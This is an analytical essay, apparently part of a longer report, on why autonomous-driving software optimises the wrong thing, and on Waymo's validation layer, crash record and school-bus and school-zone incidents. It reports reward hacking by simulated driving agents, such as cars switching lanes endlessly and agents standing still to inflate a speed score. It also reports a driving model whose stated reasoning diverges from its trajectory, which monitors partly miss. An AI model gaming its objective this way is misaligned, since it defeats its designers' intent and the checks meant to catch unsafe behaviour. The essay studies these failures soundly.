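*S* is 0 if the scoring program predicts an imminent collision. *T* is 1 if the plan keeps a safe time margin and 0 if it doesn't. *P* measures progress on a scale from 0 to 1, and *K* is 1 if the car stays near the middle of a lane.

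A car travelling at 5 m/s covers 20 m if it continues for the four seconds of the plan, and it gets full marks for progress. If it brakes at 4 m/s², it stops after about 3 m, and its progress score *P* is only 0.16. When the scoring program predicts no danger, continuing scores 1 overall and braking scores 0.65. The request to brake can outscore continuing only if the scoring program also detects the danger, in which case the safe-distance rule has added nothing.

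In Simplex, by contrast, the simple controller takes over at the edge of the recovery region, no matter how much progress the other plan would make. The checker can therefore override that plan, but every false alarm stops the car.

In another encounter, with a pedestrian in the lane, the car avoided a collision when it used the same safe-distance checker. A different rival, which monitored how uncertain the learned driver was, could act only after three warnings in a row. With that monitor, the warnings stopped too soon and the car hit the pedestrian.

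On its own, the learned driver succeeded on 63.8% of the 160 routes. It succeeded on 55.6% with the safe-distance checker and 83.8% with AutoAgent0. Since the safe-distance checker could brake only when the scoring program allowed it, these figures are weak evidence of how many collisions the checker would prevent if it controlled the brakes directly.

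## Driving programs that optimise the wrong thing

In the AutoAgent0 tests, a car kept driving towards crossing animals because its scoring formula favoured progress over braking. Failures like this can happen without a broken sensor or a bug. Engineers may have given a program the wrong objective, or two programs with sensible objectives may send conflicting commands. Some AI researchers also worry that a driving program trained with machine learning could acquire a goal that nobody gave it.

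### How many crashes a reward function accepts

Reinforcement learning trains a network by trial and error. The network drives in a simulator while a reward function adds points for things like progress and deducts them for things like collisions. Training changes the network so that it collects more points. The reward function therefore determines how much progress offsets a crash, even if its designers never considered that trade-off.

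Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, worked out how much a crash counts against the car in the points systems used in published research. They reviewed 19 papers and examined ten closely, asking the researchers for details that the papers left out. For nine of the ten, they could estimate the total points for three imaginary trips: one in which the car arrives, one in which it drives well until it crashes halfway, and one in which it stays parked.

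Almost anyone would rather leave a car parked than send it out to a certain crash. Seven of the nine reward functions gave more points for the crash. One of these seven came with the driving simulator CARLA in 2017. It gives one point per metre of progress and deducts 0.00002 points for wrecking the car completely, which is equivalent to losing 0.02 mm of progress. A car that crashes after 500 m scores about 501 points, while a parked car scores none.

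None of the seven rewards scores a crash above arriving, because a crash ends the trip and the car earns no points for the remaining distance. One of them was for a racing video game, where a crash hurts nobody. But training on such a reward gives a driving program no incentive to stay put when the trip is too dangerous.

The other two reward functions prefer parking to a certain crash, so the question is how much risk they accept. Let *S*, *I* and *C* be the points for arriving, staying parked and crashing halfway, and let *p* be the share of trips on which the car arrives. Driving and staying parked are worth the same when

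*I* = *pS* + (1 − *p*)*C*, so *p* = (*I* − *C*)/(*S* − *C*)

For every crash there are *p*/(1 − *p*) complete trips and one half-trip, which gives

distance per crash = (*p*/(1 − *p*) + ½) × length of a trip

One of the two papers trained a car to cross a junction, a trip of about 20 m. The reward function deducts 0.01 points every 0.2 seconds and 10 points for a collision, and adds one point for getting across.

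| Trip | Points | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Crosses in 4 s | 20 deductions of 0.01, plus 1 | 0.8 |
| Crashes after 2 s | 10 deductions of 0.01, minus 10 | −10.1 |
| Waits until time runs out at 20 s | 100 deductions of 0.01 | −1 |

So *p* is 9.1/10.9, or about 0.835, which means roughly five safe crossings for each crash, or one crash every 110 m. Under the other reward function, the acceptable rate is about one crash per kilometre. Knox and colleagues estimate that even this is 2,000 times the crash rate of drunk American drivers aged 16 or 17.

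These figures describe what the reward functions favour, which isn't necessarily how the trained cars drove. They also rest on assumptions, such as a trip length of 1 km when a paper didn't give one. But no plausible change to the assumptions would close a 2,000-fold gap.

### Why researchers don't just raise the penalty

For the junction, a collision penalty of *K* points makes the number of safe crossings per crash equal to (*K* − 0.9)/1.8. Requiring a million safe crossings per crash would take a penalty of about 1.8 million points, while getting across earns one point.

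A network that is just starting to learn crashes all the time, so with a penalty that large it does best by never moving. *Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Guarantees for Autonomous Driving* (2019) reports the same problem with much smaller penalties. In its simulations of a car crossing a road, a collision penalty of 1.5 gave the safest policy that still crossed in reasonable time, but with a penalty of 5 the car stayed where it started.

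Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a small penalty for crashing and raising it to its true value as the driving improves. That should get the car moving, but by the end of training, a network that crashes once in a million crossings rarely receives the penalty, so it has little to learn from.

They also suggest expressing every outcome in money. The US Department of Transportation valued a statistical life at $11.6 million in 2020. In the earlier example, driving past 50 m of parked cars at 20 mph instead of 30 took about 1.9 seconds longer. If a passenger's time is worth $20 an hour, that delay costs about one cent, so slowing down is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of a death by more than about one in a billion. This makes the trade-off explicit, though the planner still needs a good estimate of the chance that someone is behind a van.

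### Points for looking like a good driver

In 13 of the 19 papers, the network earned points for habits that usually go with good driving, such as staying in the middle of the lane, overtaking or not changing lanes. Researchers add these rewards because a network that earns points only for reaching its destination may never get there. But a penalty for changing lanes also discourages the car from moving over to give a pedestrian more room.

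All eight research teams that told Knox and colleagues how they designed their rewards had used trial and error. They trained a car, watched it drive and adjusted the points until they were satisfied. This probably catches the most obvious failures, but it fits the reward to the situations the researchers happened to watch.

*AI Finds A Way* (2026) defines reward hacking as finding an effective but unintended way to obtain reward. *Adversarial Agent Behavior Learning in Autonomous Driving Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes examples in simulated cars. A large reward for speed produced cars that only accelerated and soon crashed. Later, the cars learned to change lanes to survive longer, but got stuck switching endlessly between empty lanes. The researchers then added points for driving in the right-hand lane, another hint of the kind Knox and colleagues criticise.

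*CaRL* (2025) reports that cars trained on an earlier published reward sometimes learned to wait at green lights. That reward summed separate terms for matching a desired speed, position and direction. CaRL instead rewards the share of the route completed, multiplied by factors between 0 and 1 that reduce the reward for lesser infractions such as speeding, and treats a collision as a major infraction. A simpler reward gives the network fewer terms to exploit, but also less guidance early in training.

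Some simulated traffic agents in *Controllable Sim Agents with Behavior Latents* (2026) raised their speed score by mostly standing still. The speed score alone would have suggested success, but the researchers found the problem because they also measured how many agents had stalled.

Benchmarks can have the same weakness. One scores a planned path only by where the car would be after three and five seconds. A planner trained on that score could swerve between those times without being penalised, so *Driving Intents Amplify Planning-Oriented Reinforcement Learning* (2026) checks the path at every second from one to five during training. *When Shared Rollouts Fail in Defensive Driving Evaluation* (2026) reports that planners with no perception have looked competitive on another benchmark. This is probably because a car usually keeps moving much as it was, so a program can often predict its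 path without sensing the road.

A reward that tolerates crashes can be useful in training. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) describes simulated cars that share the road, each with a random weight between 0 and 1 for collisions in its reward. Some cars put avoiding collisions above everything else and others largely ignore them, which exposes the network to a wide range of traffic. The low weights would be unacceptable in a car on a real street.

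Nearly all of this evidence comes from simulators. But *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that the objective functions in conventional planners have the same limitations, and it found that researchers were still paying too little attention to reward design.

### Copying what drivers do

Engineers can avoid writing a reward function by training a network to imitate recorded human driving. The network's objective is then to drive like the people in the recordings. Mobileye gives rolling stops as an example of how this goes wrong. Many drivers slow down at a stop sign without stopping, and a network might learn to do the same because it tends to reproduce common behaviour rather than behaviour that is correct but rare.

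Suppose 70% of the recorded drivers cross the line at 2 m/s and 30% stop. If training penalises the squared difference between the network's speed and the driver's, the best speed for the network to output is the average, 1.4 m/s. If training favours the most common behaviour, the best output is 2 m/s. The car doesn't stop in either case, and more recordings of the same kind would only make the estimate more precise.

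Mobileye, which sells a competing design, says that a system "might" learn rolling stops but offers no measurements. Its argument that this could happen is still sound, because the training objective does not distinguish bad habits from good ones.

Engineers can remove rolling stops from the recordings or add a rule for stop signs. Habits that nobody has identified are harder to deal with. For example, many people drive past parked vans at 30 mph, and pedestrians rarely step out from behind them. The recordings therefore contain thousands of examples of this habit, and perhaps none in which it leads to a collision.

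### Four functions that work alone and fail together

A car can also fail when each of its programs has a sensible objective. Ben Abdessalem, Panichella and colleagues (2018), in *Testing Autonomous Cars for Feature Interaction Failures using Many-Objective Search*, studied this in two simulated systems from IEE, a company in Luxembourg. Both had the same four functions:

| Function | What it is responsible for |
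|---|---|
| Pedestrian protection | Not hitting pedestrians |
| Automatic emergency braking | Not hitting other vehicles |
| Cruise control | Keeping a safe distance from the car ahead |
| Sign recognition | Stopping at stop signs and keeping to speed limits |

All four can brake and accelerate. Even pedestrian protection accelerates once the road is clear, to bring the car back to its earlier speed. If cruise control signals the car to speed up and keep pace with the car ahead while a pedestrian is stepping into the road, the car receives two opposite commands. Priority rules determine which command the car follows, and these rules differed between the two systems.

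The researchers wrote a program to search for scenarios in which the rules chose badly. Each scenario set the starting positions and speeds of the car, a car ahead and a pedestrian, as well as the pedestrian's direction, the location of a traffic sign and the amount of fog. The program simulated a batch of scenarios, kept those closest to a failure, then combined and randomly altered them to make the next batch. It measured closeness separately for each branch of the priority rules and each safety requirement.

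| Score | What the scenario has achieved |
|---|---|
| Above 2 | It has not reached that branch of the rules |
| Above 1, up to 2 | It has reached the branch, but the rules have not replaced the responsible function's command with a less safe one |
| Above 0, up to 1 | The rules have done so, but the car has not broken the requirement |
| 0 | The car has broken the requirement |

The researchers then ran the responsible function alone in the same scenario. They counted a failure only if the function met its requirement alone, which suggested that the combination had caused the failure.

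In 12 hours, the search found an average of 5.9 failures in one system and 7.2 in the other. A simpler search that aimed only to reach every branch of the rules did so, but found an average of only 0.4 and 1.8 failures. Using each rule once is therefore a poor test of whether the rules are safe. IEE's engineers reviewed four of the failures, none of which they had known about. They agreed that the interaction had caused the failures and found ways to change the rules.

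IEE kept its rules confidential, but a follow-up on two systems with the same four functions gives a simplified set. Ben Abdessalem, Panichella and colleagues (2020), in *Automated Repair of Feature Interaction Failures in Automated Driving Systems*, explain that each system had 204 rules. The car checks them in order and obeys the first that applies:

1. If a pedestrian is near and a collision is close, use pedestrian protection.
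2. If another object is in front and a collision is close, use emergency braking.
3. If the car ahead is going faster, use cruise control.
4. If the car is over the speed limit and near the sign, use sign recognition.
5. If there is a stop sign, use sign recognition.

In one failure, the car followed a faster one past a speed limit sign and kept speeding. The cruise control rule applied first, so the driving program never reached the speed limit rule. A repair program fixed this by swapping the two rules and making the speed limit rule apply further from the sign. In the simplified list of rules, the stop sign rule still comes last, so a car behind a faster one would drive through a stop sign. The full set may contain other rules that prevent this.

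The numbers in the rules matter as much as their order. Suppose "near" in the pedestrian rule means within 20 m, which is just enough to stop from 30 mph. At 45 mph the car needs 39 m to stop, so if it started to respond at 20 m, it would hit the pedestrian at about 36 mph. Pedestrian protection might have braked in time if the rules had allowed it.

The repair program fixed every known failure, taking five hours on average for one system and 11 for the other. However, it checked its repairs against only nine test scenarios for one system and seven for the other. The engineers had mostly proposed adding a new rule for each failure. They agreed that a longer list of rules would be harder to maintain and might introduce new faults, and said they could not have found the program's repairs by hand.

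### Drivers that come to depend on a safety filter

A safety filter is a layer that replaces each unsafe command with a safe command, usually the one closest to the original. It is useful in training because the network can experiment without crashing, but the network may learn to rely on it.

In *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL* (2026), Gadipudi, Sojoudi and Tomlin trained simulated robots with a safety filter. When they removed the filter, robots trained with a standard algorithm collided in 98% of episodes.

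Suppose a robot is heading for a wall and the filter limits it to 1 m/s. Whether the network outputs 2 m/s or 3 m/s, the robot moves at 1 m/s and the reward is the same. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (2025) calls this action aliasing. Training never includes the result of the network's original command, so it does little to steer the network towards safer ones. The filter also keeps the robot out of near-collisions, so the network isn't trained to escape from them.

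This matters for any argument that two layers are safer than one. Suppose a filter fails on one trip in 10,000. If the driving program alone would crash on one trip in 1,000, and the two fail independently, the car crashes once in 10 million trips. If the program alone would crash on 98 trips in 100, the car crashes about once in 10,000 trips, so the program adds almost no protection beyond the filter.

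Gadipudi and colleagues reduced the network's dependence on the filter by training it only on the commands the robots actually carried out. They also created artificial near-collisions and taught the network what the filter would do in each. Robots that sensed only their surroundings then had no collisions in 1,800 episodes without the filter. This is a great improvement, but still consistent with a true rate of up to about one collision in 600 episodes. Versions that could observe the whole scene collided in up to 8.3% of episodes.

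Dependence is less of a problem if the filter always stays on. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proves that a network trained and used with the same filter can eventually perform as well as one trained to respect the safety limits. The proof assumes that the filter prevents every violation and interferes no more than it has to. No filter on a real car can be guaranteed to do this, because it relies on imperfect sensors.

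Networks can also learn to need less correction. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with a Predictive Safety Filter for Motion Planning* (2025), a filter corrected a drifting car heavily at first and less often as training went on. The robots in *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) learned to "cooperate with the filter" by choosing tactics that it would not override. Fewer corrections are a good sign only if the filter identifies danger correctly. If it does not account for people who are about to step off the kerb, training to avoid corrections will not teach the network to slow down for them.

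These experiments used robots, small drones and a drifting car, so the 98% can't be used to estimate the rate in any robotaxi. A developer can easily run the same test in a simulator by switching the filter off and counting the crashes. The developer would need to repeat the test after retraining, since Terrosi and colleagues found that further training can also make a monitor less useful.

### When the stated reason doesn't match the path

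Some recent driving networks produce a sentence of reasoning along with each trajectory, such as "slow down for the red traffic light". If the sentence explained the trajectory, engineers could use it to check the network's goal.

Yu, Feng and Elbaum (2026), in *Drive the Thoughts*, tested this on Alpamayo 1.5, an open driving model from Nvidia. They collected 150 pairs of sentences and trajectories in simulation and judged the sentences first. A third of the sentences were unreliable, usually because they described something that wasn't there. In one example, the model's stated reason for keeping its distance was a vehicle directly ahead, but that vehicle was in the next lane.

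Of the 100 reliable sentences, 26 came with a trajectory that did something else.

| Trajectory | Number | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Matches the reasoning | 74 | 2 (3%) |
| Does not match | 26 | 7 (27%) |

A mismatch is therefore a useful warning sign, although nine unsafe trajectories are too few for a precise comparison. Yu and colleagues chose the scenes to cover many kinds of driving, so the percentages don't show how often mismatches occur on ordinary trips. Their automatic monitor caught most of the unsafe mismatches but also raised many false alarms. No monitor of this kind can detect a dangerous path that matches a dangerous plan.

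Training a driving model to produce better trajectories doesn't necessarily make its stated reasons fit them. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (2026) found that the model versions with the most accurate trajectories were among the most likely to give reasons that didn't fit. Training the model to make its reasons and trajectories agree improved consistency but made the trajectories about 5% less accurate.

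Even a perfect match wouldn't show that the reasoning caused the trajectory. To test that, researchers have to change the reasoning and see whether the trajectory changes too. *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (2026) takes this approach. Results so far differ between models. Yu and colleagues cite a study in which Alpamayo 1.5's reasoning influenced its driving, but ORION's had no effect.

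### Bad objectives, conflicts and goals that nobody specified

People sometimes describe all these failures as a car "wanting" the wrong thing. That description covers three different claims, some of which have much stronger evidence than others.

| Claim | Evidence in driving |
|---|---|
| A program has a badly specified objective | Strong in simulation, including rewards that favour a crash over parking. On the road, Uber's one-second delay traded emergency braking for fewer false alarms |
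| Two programs' objectives conflict | Strong in simulation, including the failures in IEE's systems. On the road, Uber switched off Volvo's braking partly because the car had no rule for choosing between the two systems |
| A learned driver has acquired a goal that nobody specified | No clear case |

The idea of an unspecified goal comes from *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019) by Evan Hubinger and colleagues. They use the term mesa-optimisation for when a network learns to search among possible plans and score them by an objective of its own. Training rewards the network's behaviour, so it can't distinguish between two internal objectives that produce the same behaviour in every training situation, even though they may produce different behaviour later.

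An ordinary planner also searches through possible paths and scores them, but engineers wrote its objective and can look it up. An end-to-end network might have learned to search and score internally, or it might have learned only a large collection of responses to camera images, and its driving could look the same either way.

Suppose that in training, the best route always happened to follow the car ahead. On the road, the car ahead turns into a car park and the network follows it, away from the passenger's destination. A simple habit of steering towards the nearest car would explain this mistake. It would be evidence of a goal if the network found another way in when the entrance was blocked, and kept doing so in layouts it had never encountered. The evidence would be stronger if researchers found and changed the part of the network that scored possible plans, and the car then went somewhere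 else, as they had predicted. They would also have to show that training hadn't simply rewarded following the car ahead.

None of the failures above passes that test. The earlier reward that led cars to wait at green lights sometimes gave more points for worse driving, so the network may just have learned what it was rewarded for. Robots that crash without their filter never learned to avoid crashing, but they need not be trying to crash. A mismatch between a network's sentence and its trajectory could be explained by poor training of the link between the two outputs alone.

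This is only weak evidence that unspecified goals don't arise, because hardly any of these experiments tested for them. A driving network that plans a few seconds ahead, as Alpamayo does with its 6.4-second trajectories, probably benefits less from a long-term goal than an AI agent that works on a task for days. For now, a developer with limited time would do better to check how the reward function scores a crash.

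## Waymo: a learned driver checked by a validation layer

Most of the failures in the previous section happened in simulators. Waymo, the self-driving company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, uses a learned driver on city streets with nobody at the wheel. An onboard validation layer checks the trajectories the learned driver proposes. Waymo publishes its mileage and crash counts, so outsiders know a good deal about how safe its cars are but much less about how the validation layer works.

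### From sensor data to an approved trajectory

Waymo set out its design in December 2025 in *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* and added some detail the following August in *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles*. The core is a foundation model, a large neural network that Waymo adapts to several jobs. In the car, the process has four steps:

1. One part of the model combines camera, lidar and radar data into a list of objects and a more detailed numerical description of the scene.
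2. A second part, which Waymo trained using Google's Gemini, interprets unusual scenes from camera images. If a vehicle is on fire ahead, the lane may be clear, but this part can prompt the car to turn around.
3. A decoder uses the output of both parts to predict what other road users will do and to generate trajectories for the car. It also produces signals for validating those trajectories.
4. The validation layer checks every proposed trajectory against physical limits and traffic law. If a trajectory breaks a limit or risks a collision, the layer acts as a "hard backstop".

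The full model is too large to run in a car, so Waymo trains a smaller one to reproduce its behaviour. Waymo added the validation layer because it is hard to understand how a pure end-to-end network reaches its decisions.

Waymo also has a critic, which analyses recorded driving, flags mistakes and supplies feedback for training. It works offline, so it can't brake the car. Waymo argues that without a good critic, the driver would be "grading its own homework". But Waymo adapts the driver, the critic and the simulator from the same foundation model. If that model represents a hazard badly, the car may drive into it, the simulator may not reproduce it and the critic may not flag it. Waymo also uses feedback from passengers and local residents, which doesn't have this weakness.

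### How independent the layer is

Waymo calls the layer "separate" and "independent", but gives few details that would let an outsider judge this.

| Question | What Waymo states | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| What does the layer use as evidence? | The driving model produces signals for validation, and its list of objects makes safety checks possible | Whether the layer has any perception or sensors of its own |
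| How does it judge a trajectory? | It is "AI-based" and uses techniques such as reinforcement learning | Which checks are fixed rules and which are learned |
| What happens after a rejection? | The layer is a "hard backstop" | Whether the car brakes, follows a second trajectory or waits for a new one |
| How well does it work? | No figures | How many unsafe trajectories it approves and how many sound ones it rejects |

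The validation layer probably relies at least partly on the driving model's perception of the street. If so, it might not catch a pedestrian the model has missed. Waymo may have given the layer a second source of perception without describing it, but the word "independent" isn't enough to establish that. Waymo has not published a test of how often the driving model and the layer are wrong at the same time.

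Waymo's validation layer also uses AI. In the Simplex designs, engineers could trust the checker because it was simple enough to prove correct. A learned checker is harder to prove correct, but it may distinguish a tight but sensible manoeuvre from a dangerous one better than any rule engineers could write, and so reject fewer sound trajectories. If Waymo trains the checker by reinforcement learning, the reward function determines how many needless interventions count as much as one missed hazard. Waymo has not disclosed that trade-off.

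### What 271 million miles show

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Atlanta, Austin and the San Francisco Bay Area, according to Waymo. The table compares their crashes, regardless of fault, with the number expected from human drivers over the same distance. The counts in the first three rows are calculated from the differences and percentages that Waymo gives.

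| Type of crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% |
| Airbag inflated in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% |
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% |
| Injury crash with a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| Injury crash with a cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% |
| Injury crash with a motorcycle | 43 | 8 | 82% |

The figures for human drivers come from police reports and estimates of miles driven in the same areas. They cover passenger vehicles on ordinary streets but not freeways. Waymo gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most, because busy districts have more crashes.

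People don't report every crash to the police, so Waymo also raises the human figure for injury crashes, using a federal estimate that 32% go unreported. Without this correction, the expected number of injury crashes falls to about 700 and the reduction to 74%. Waymo's claim of 841 fewer injury crashes, which it called "unequivocal" in September 2026, would become about 510. Some correction is fair, since Waymo has to report every injury crash to NHTSA, but the true share of crashes that go unreported in these cities is uncertain. Waymo makes no such correction for crashes with serious injuries or airbag deployments.

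Three serious crashes are too few to measure the reduction precisely. By the standard method for rare events, three is consistent with a long-run average of 0.6 to 8.8 over the same distance, so the reduction could be between 85% and 99%. Judging by Waymo's earlier figures, the count was also three at the end of 2025, when the human benchmark predicted 38. Since then the prediction has risen by 20 and the count hasn't changed. That is impressive, though the latest months may be incomplete, because Waymo counts a crash as serious only once it has obtained the police report.

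Waymo doesn't report deaths separately, because it has driven too few miles for a reliable comparison. If human drivers on the same streets had one fatal crash every 100 million miles, they would have about 2.7 in the distance Waymo has covered. A fleet just as dangerous would have a 7% chance of having none over that distance, so even a record of no fatal crashes would fall slightly short of the usual 95% confidence standard for showing that Waymo is safer.

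### Outside checks and objections

The best outside check is IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), which covers about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. The researchers read the reports that companies had sent to NHTSA and judged which crashes an ordinary person would have reported to the police. Waymo's cars had 64 of these. That was 68% fewer per mile than human drivers, and they also had 81% fewer injury crashes. The reduction was 76% in Phoenix but only 35% in San Francisco. In Austin the rate was 4% higher than for human drivers, though the sample was small.

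This comparison is probably unfair to Waymo, since Waymo's figures include crashes that a person should have reported, while the human figures include only those that people did report. It still depends on Waymo for the mileage, and other robotaxi companies don't publish theirs. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger consider the method unsustainable as fleets grow because it requires so much reading (*Rise of the machines*, 2026).

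Other objections concern which miles Waymo drives and which humans it compares itself with:

- Quartz (2026) reports analysts' point that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has already mapped. The record therefore can't be extended to country roads, and the human benchmark contains no appreciable snow either.
- Nearly half of Waymo's miles in California carry no passenger, according to Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*. An empty car has nobody inside to injure. Waymo replies that airbags inflate whether or not anyone is in the car, and the reduction in airbag crashes is just as large. Empty seats can't explain the fall in injuries to pedestrians either.
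- The benchmark includes drunk and distracted drivers, and people in old cars. Waymo cites an insurance study over 25 million miles in which its cars had 92% fewer bodily injury claims than human-driven cars in general and 90% fewer than recent models. The age of the cars therefore explains little of the difference. Nobody has a comparable figure for sober, attentive drivers, because nobody knows how many miles people drive in that condition.

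Even with generous allowances for all of this, Waymo's cars injure far fewer people per mile than human drivers do on the same streets.

### Why the record doesn't measure the layer

A crash count can't show whether safety comes from the learned driver or the validation layer. One dangerous trajectory gets through if the driver proposes ten over a given distance and the layer stops nine, but also if a better driver proposes only one and the layer stops none. Waymo's maps, its remote staff and its cars' compliance with speed limits also affect the count.

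Waymo could separate these effects by running the same simulated trips with the layer on and off, as Terrosi and colleagues did with their monitor, and repeating the test after each retraining. The public record pools all of Waymo's software releases, and nearly two thirds of the miles date from before 2026. Waymo points out that studies of emergency braking pool different manufacturers' systems too. Pooling is reasonable for measuring the benefit of robotaxis so far, but it doesn't show how well the current layer works with the current driver.

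If the validation layer often stopped the car for no reason, the car would probably get hit from behind. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's cars were 40% less likely than human drivers' cars to be hit this way. Frequent needless hard stops are therefore unlikely, but crash rates don't measure how often the layer rejects a sound trajectory without causing a crash.

### The child in Santa Monica

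The collision of 23 January 2026, in which a Waymo car hit a nine-year-old near her school, shows what a fast reaction can and can't achieve. The unoccupied car had just dropped off a passenger in front of the school and turned left into 24th Street. Five vehicles were queuing at a stop sign in the opposite lane. According to the NTSB, the girl got out of the last one and crossed quickly between it and the large SUV in front. NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026) describes the SUV as double-parked, but the NTSB based its account on video from the school and the car.

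The car was travelling at 17 mph when it braked, and Waymo said it had slowed to under 6 mph when it hit the girl. She walked to the kerb with minor injuries and did not need an ambulance.

Waymo also stated that, according to its model, a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph. An impact at 6 mph has less than a fifth of the energy of one at 14 mph. In its research, Waymo uses a model driver called NIEON, short for "non-impaired with eyes on the conflict". This is a stricter comparison than average human driving, which includes people who are drunk or looking at a phone.

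The claim is plausible. With braking of 7 m/s², slowing from 17 to 6 mph takes 3.6 m, and slowing from 17 to 14 mph takes 1.3 m. A car at 17 mph covers the 2.3 m difference in 0.3 seconds, so the claim implies that Waymo's software began braking about 0.3 seconds before the modelled human would have. But the comparison assumes that the human would have approached at the same speed as the car, and an attentive driver who saw a school and a queue of parents' cars might already have been going more slowly.

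A small difference in approach speed would have mattered a great deal. Over a fixed braking distance, a car loses a fixed amount of speed squared. Here that amount is 17² − 6² = 253, so a car that began braking just as hard at the same spot would have reached the girl at

impact speed = √(approach speed² − 253)

| Approach speed | Impact speed |
|---|---|
| 25 mph, the limit at that spot | 19 mph |
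| 20 mph | 12 mph |
| 17 mph, as happened | 6 mph |
| 16 mph | Under 2 mph |
| 15 mph | Stops before reaching her |

The real differences would be larger, because a faster car also travels further before its brakes take effect.

The 15 mph row matters because the crash happened about 40 feet (12 m) past the end of a 15 mph school zone. Newton, in *NTSB Offers Initial Assessment of Waymo Crash Near Grant Elementary*, argues that the car was probably over that limit moments earlier. This is possible, but a car accelerating gently at 1 m/s² goes from 15 to 17 mph in about 6 m, so the Waymo could also have left the zone at a legal speed. The NTSB doesn't give the car's speed inside the zone. Newton also reports that the agency found no recklessness, but the NTSB's preliminary account contains no such judgement.

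There is a good case that 17 mph was acceptable. It was 8 mph below the limit, and Santa Monica police told the Santa Monica Daily Press that the girl had crossed away from the crosswalk and the crossing guard on duty. William Riggs, a University of San Francisco academic quoted in KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School*, pointed out that many people break the limit in school zones and Waymo's cars don't. No car can be ready for a running child behind every vehicle, because it would have to drive at under 2 mph, by the earlier calculation for passing parked vans.

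But a child is much more likely to step out beside a queue of cars outside a school at drop-off time than on an ordinary street. Driving at 15 mph instead of 17 adds less than two seconds per 100 m. The car should have been going more slowly, even though its speed was legal and its reaction was good.

NHTSA is investigating whether the car showed "appropriate caution". As of September 2026, the NTSB had only preliminary findings and had not determined a probable cause. Neither agency has reported what the validation layer did. Before the girl appeared, the car was below the speed limit and nothing was in its lane, so a layer that checks for visible obstacles and broken traffic laws would have had no basis for rejecting the trajectory.

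After the collision, the car stopped almost immediately and stayed in its lane. A remote assistance agent called the emergency services and only later directed the car to the kerb. This sequence is close to what Koopman recommended after the Cruise crash.

### Passing stopped school buses

American drivers generally have to stop for a school bus that is letting children on or off with its red lights flashing and its stop sign extended. In October 2025, NHTSA began investigating reports that Waymo's cars were passing such buses. Public schools in Austin recorded 19 violations and those in Atlanta six, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). In one Austin case, a car stopped briefly, then drove on while a student was crossing the road.

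Waymo filed a recall on 10 December 2025, covering the software of 3,067 vehicles. It told NHTSA that it had finished installing the fix on 17 November, but the violations continued. On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query covering 2,895 vehicles to find out whether the fix was adequate. Most of the incidents it had identified happened after the fix, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), though the total is confidential. Waymo replied that it had greatly improved its cars' behaviour near school buses and had received no citations since March.

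The fix may have helped even though most of the incidents came after it. A school year has about three months before 17 November and six months after it, so a fix that halved the rate would still leave about as many incidents after that date as before. Waymo's mileage in Austin was also growing fast, roughly doubling in the first half of 2026. The incidents do show that the problem outlasted a recall meant to end it, but a citation count is a poor measure of progress because police and schools don't catch every violation.

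The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes one of the later incidents. On the morning of 12 January, a school bus stopped on a street in Austin with its red lights flashing and two stop arms out. An empty Waymo car coming the other way stopped for it, then sent Waymo's remote assistance staff the prompt "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Michigan answered "No". The car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out, but nobody was hurt.

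The software correctly stopped the car and flagged the right question, but the human agent gave the wrong answer. The arbitration rule let that answer override the camera evidence of a bus with active signals. The comparison used for Cruise applies here too, since waiting a little longer behind a bus does little harm, while driving past children who are boarding can kill one. A single "No" should not have been enough to release the car while that evidence remained in view. Waymo could require a second agent to confirm the answer, or have the car wait until the stop arms fold in.

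Five other vehicles passed the bus. A network trained on recordings of human driving could learn to do the same, just as Mobileye warned that one could learn rolling stops. Neither Waymo nor the investigators have reported that this was the cause.

None of these incidents affects Waymo's crash statistics, because none involved a crash. If a car can pass thousands of buses illegally for each child it hits, the injury count can stay at zero for years despite the risk. For this kind of failure, violations provide an earlier warning and more information than the fleet's crash record.

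### Rules that depend on recognising the situation

In June 2026, Waymo recalled nearly 4,000 robotaxis after several had driven past ramp closures into construction sites, as Miller (2026) reports in *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*. A closed ramp and a stopped school bus create a similar problem for a validation layer. The way ahead may be physically clear, and the trajectory is wrong only because the closure or the bus means the car must not proceed.

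| Check | What the layer has to know |
|---|---|
| Will the car hit something? | That something is there, and how it is moving |
| Is the car too fast for the bend? | The car's speed and the shape of the road |
| May the car pass this bus? | That it is a school bus and that its signals are active |
| May the car use this ramp? | That these particular cones or signs close it |

The first two checks can work even if the software can't identify an object, but the last two work only if some part of the system has recognised the situation. A layer with a correct rule about school buses can still approve a trajectory past one if the system registers the bus's active signals as off.

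Waymo hasn't explained what the validation layer did in the school-bus or construction-zone incidents. The layer may have used the same mistaken labels as the learned driver, or it may not have had a suitable rule. In the January incident, it may have accepted the remote agent's answer. But in each case where a car completed an illegal manoeuvre, the layer either approved the trajectory or failed to stop it. Since Waymo says the layer checks every trajectory against traffic law, the layer failed in these cases as well as the driver.

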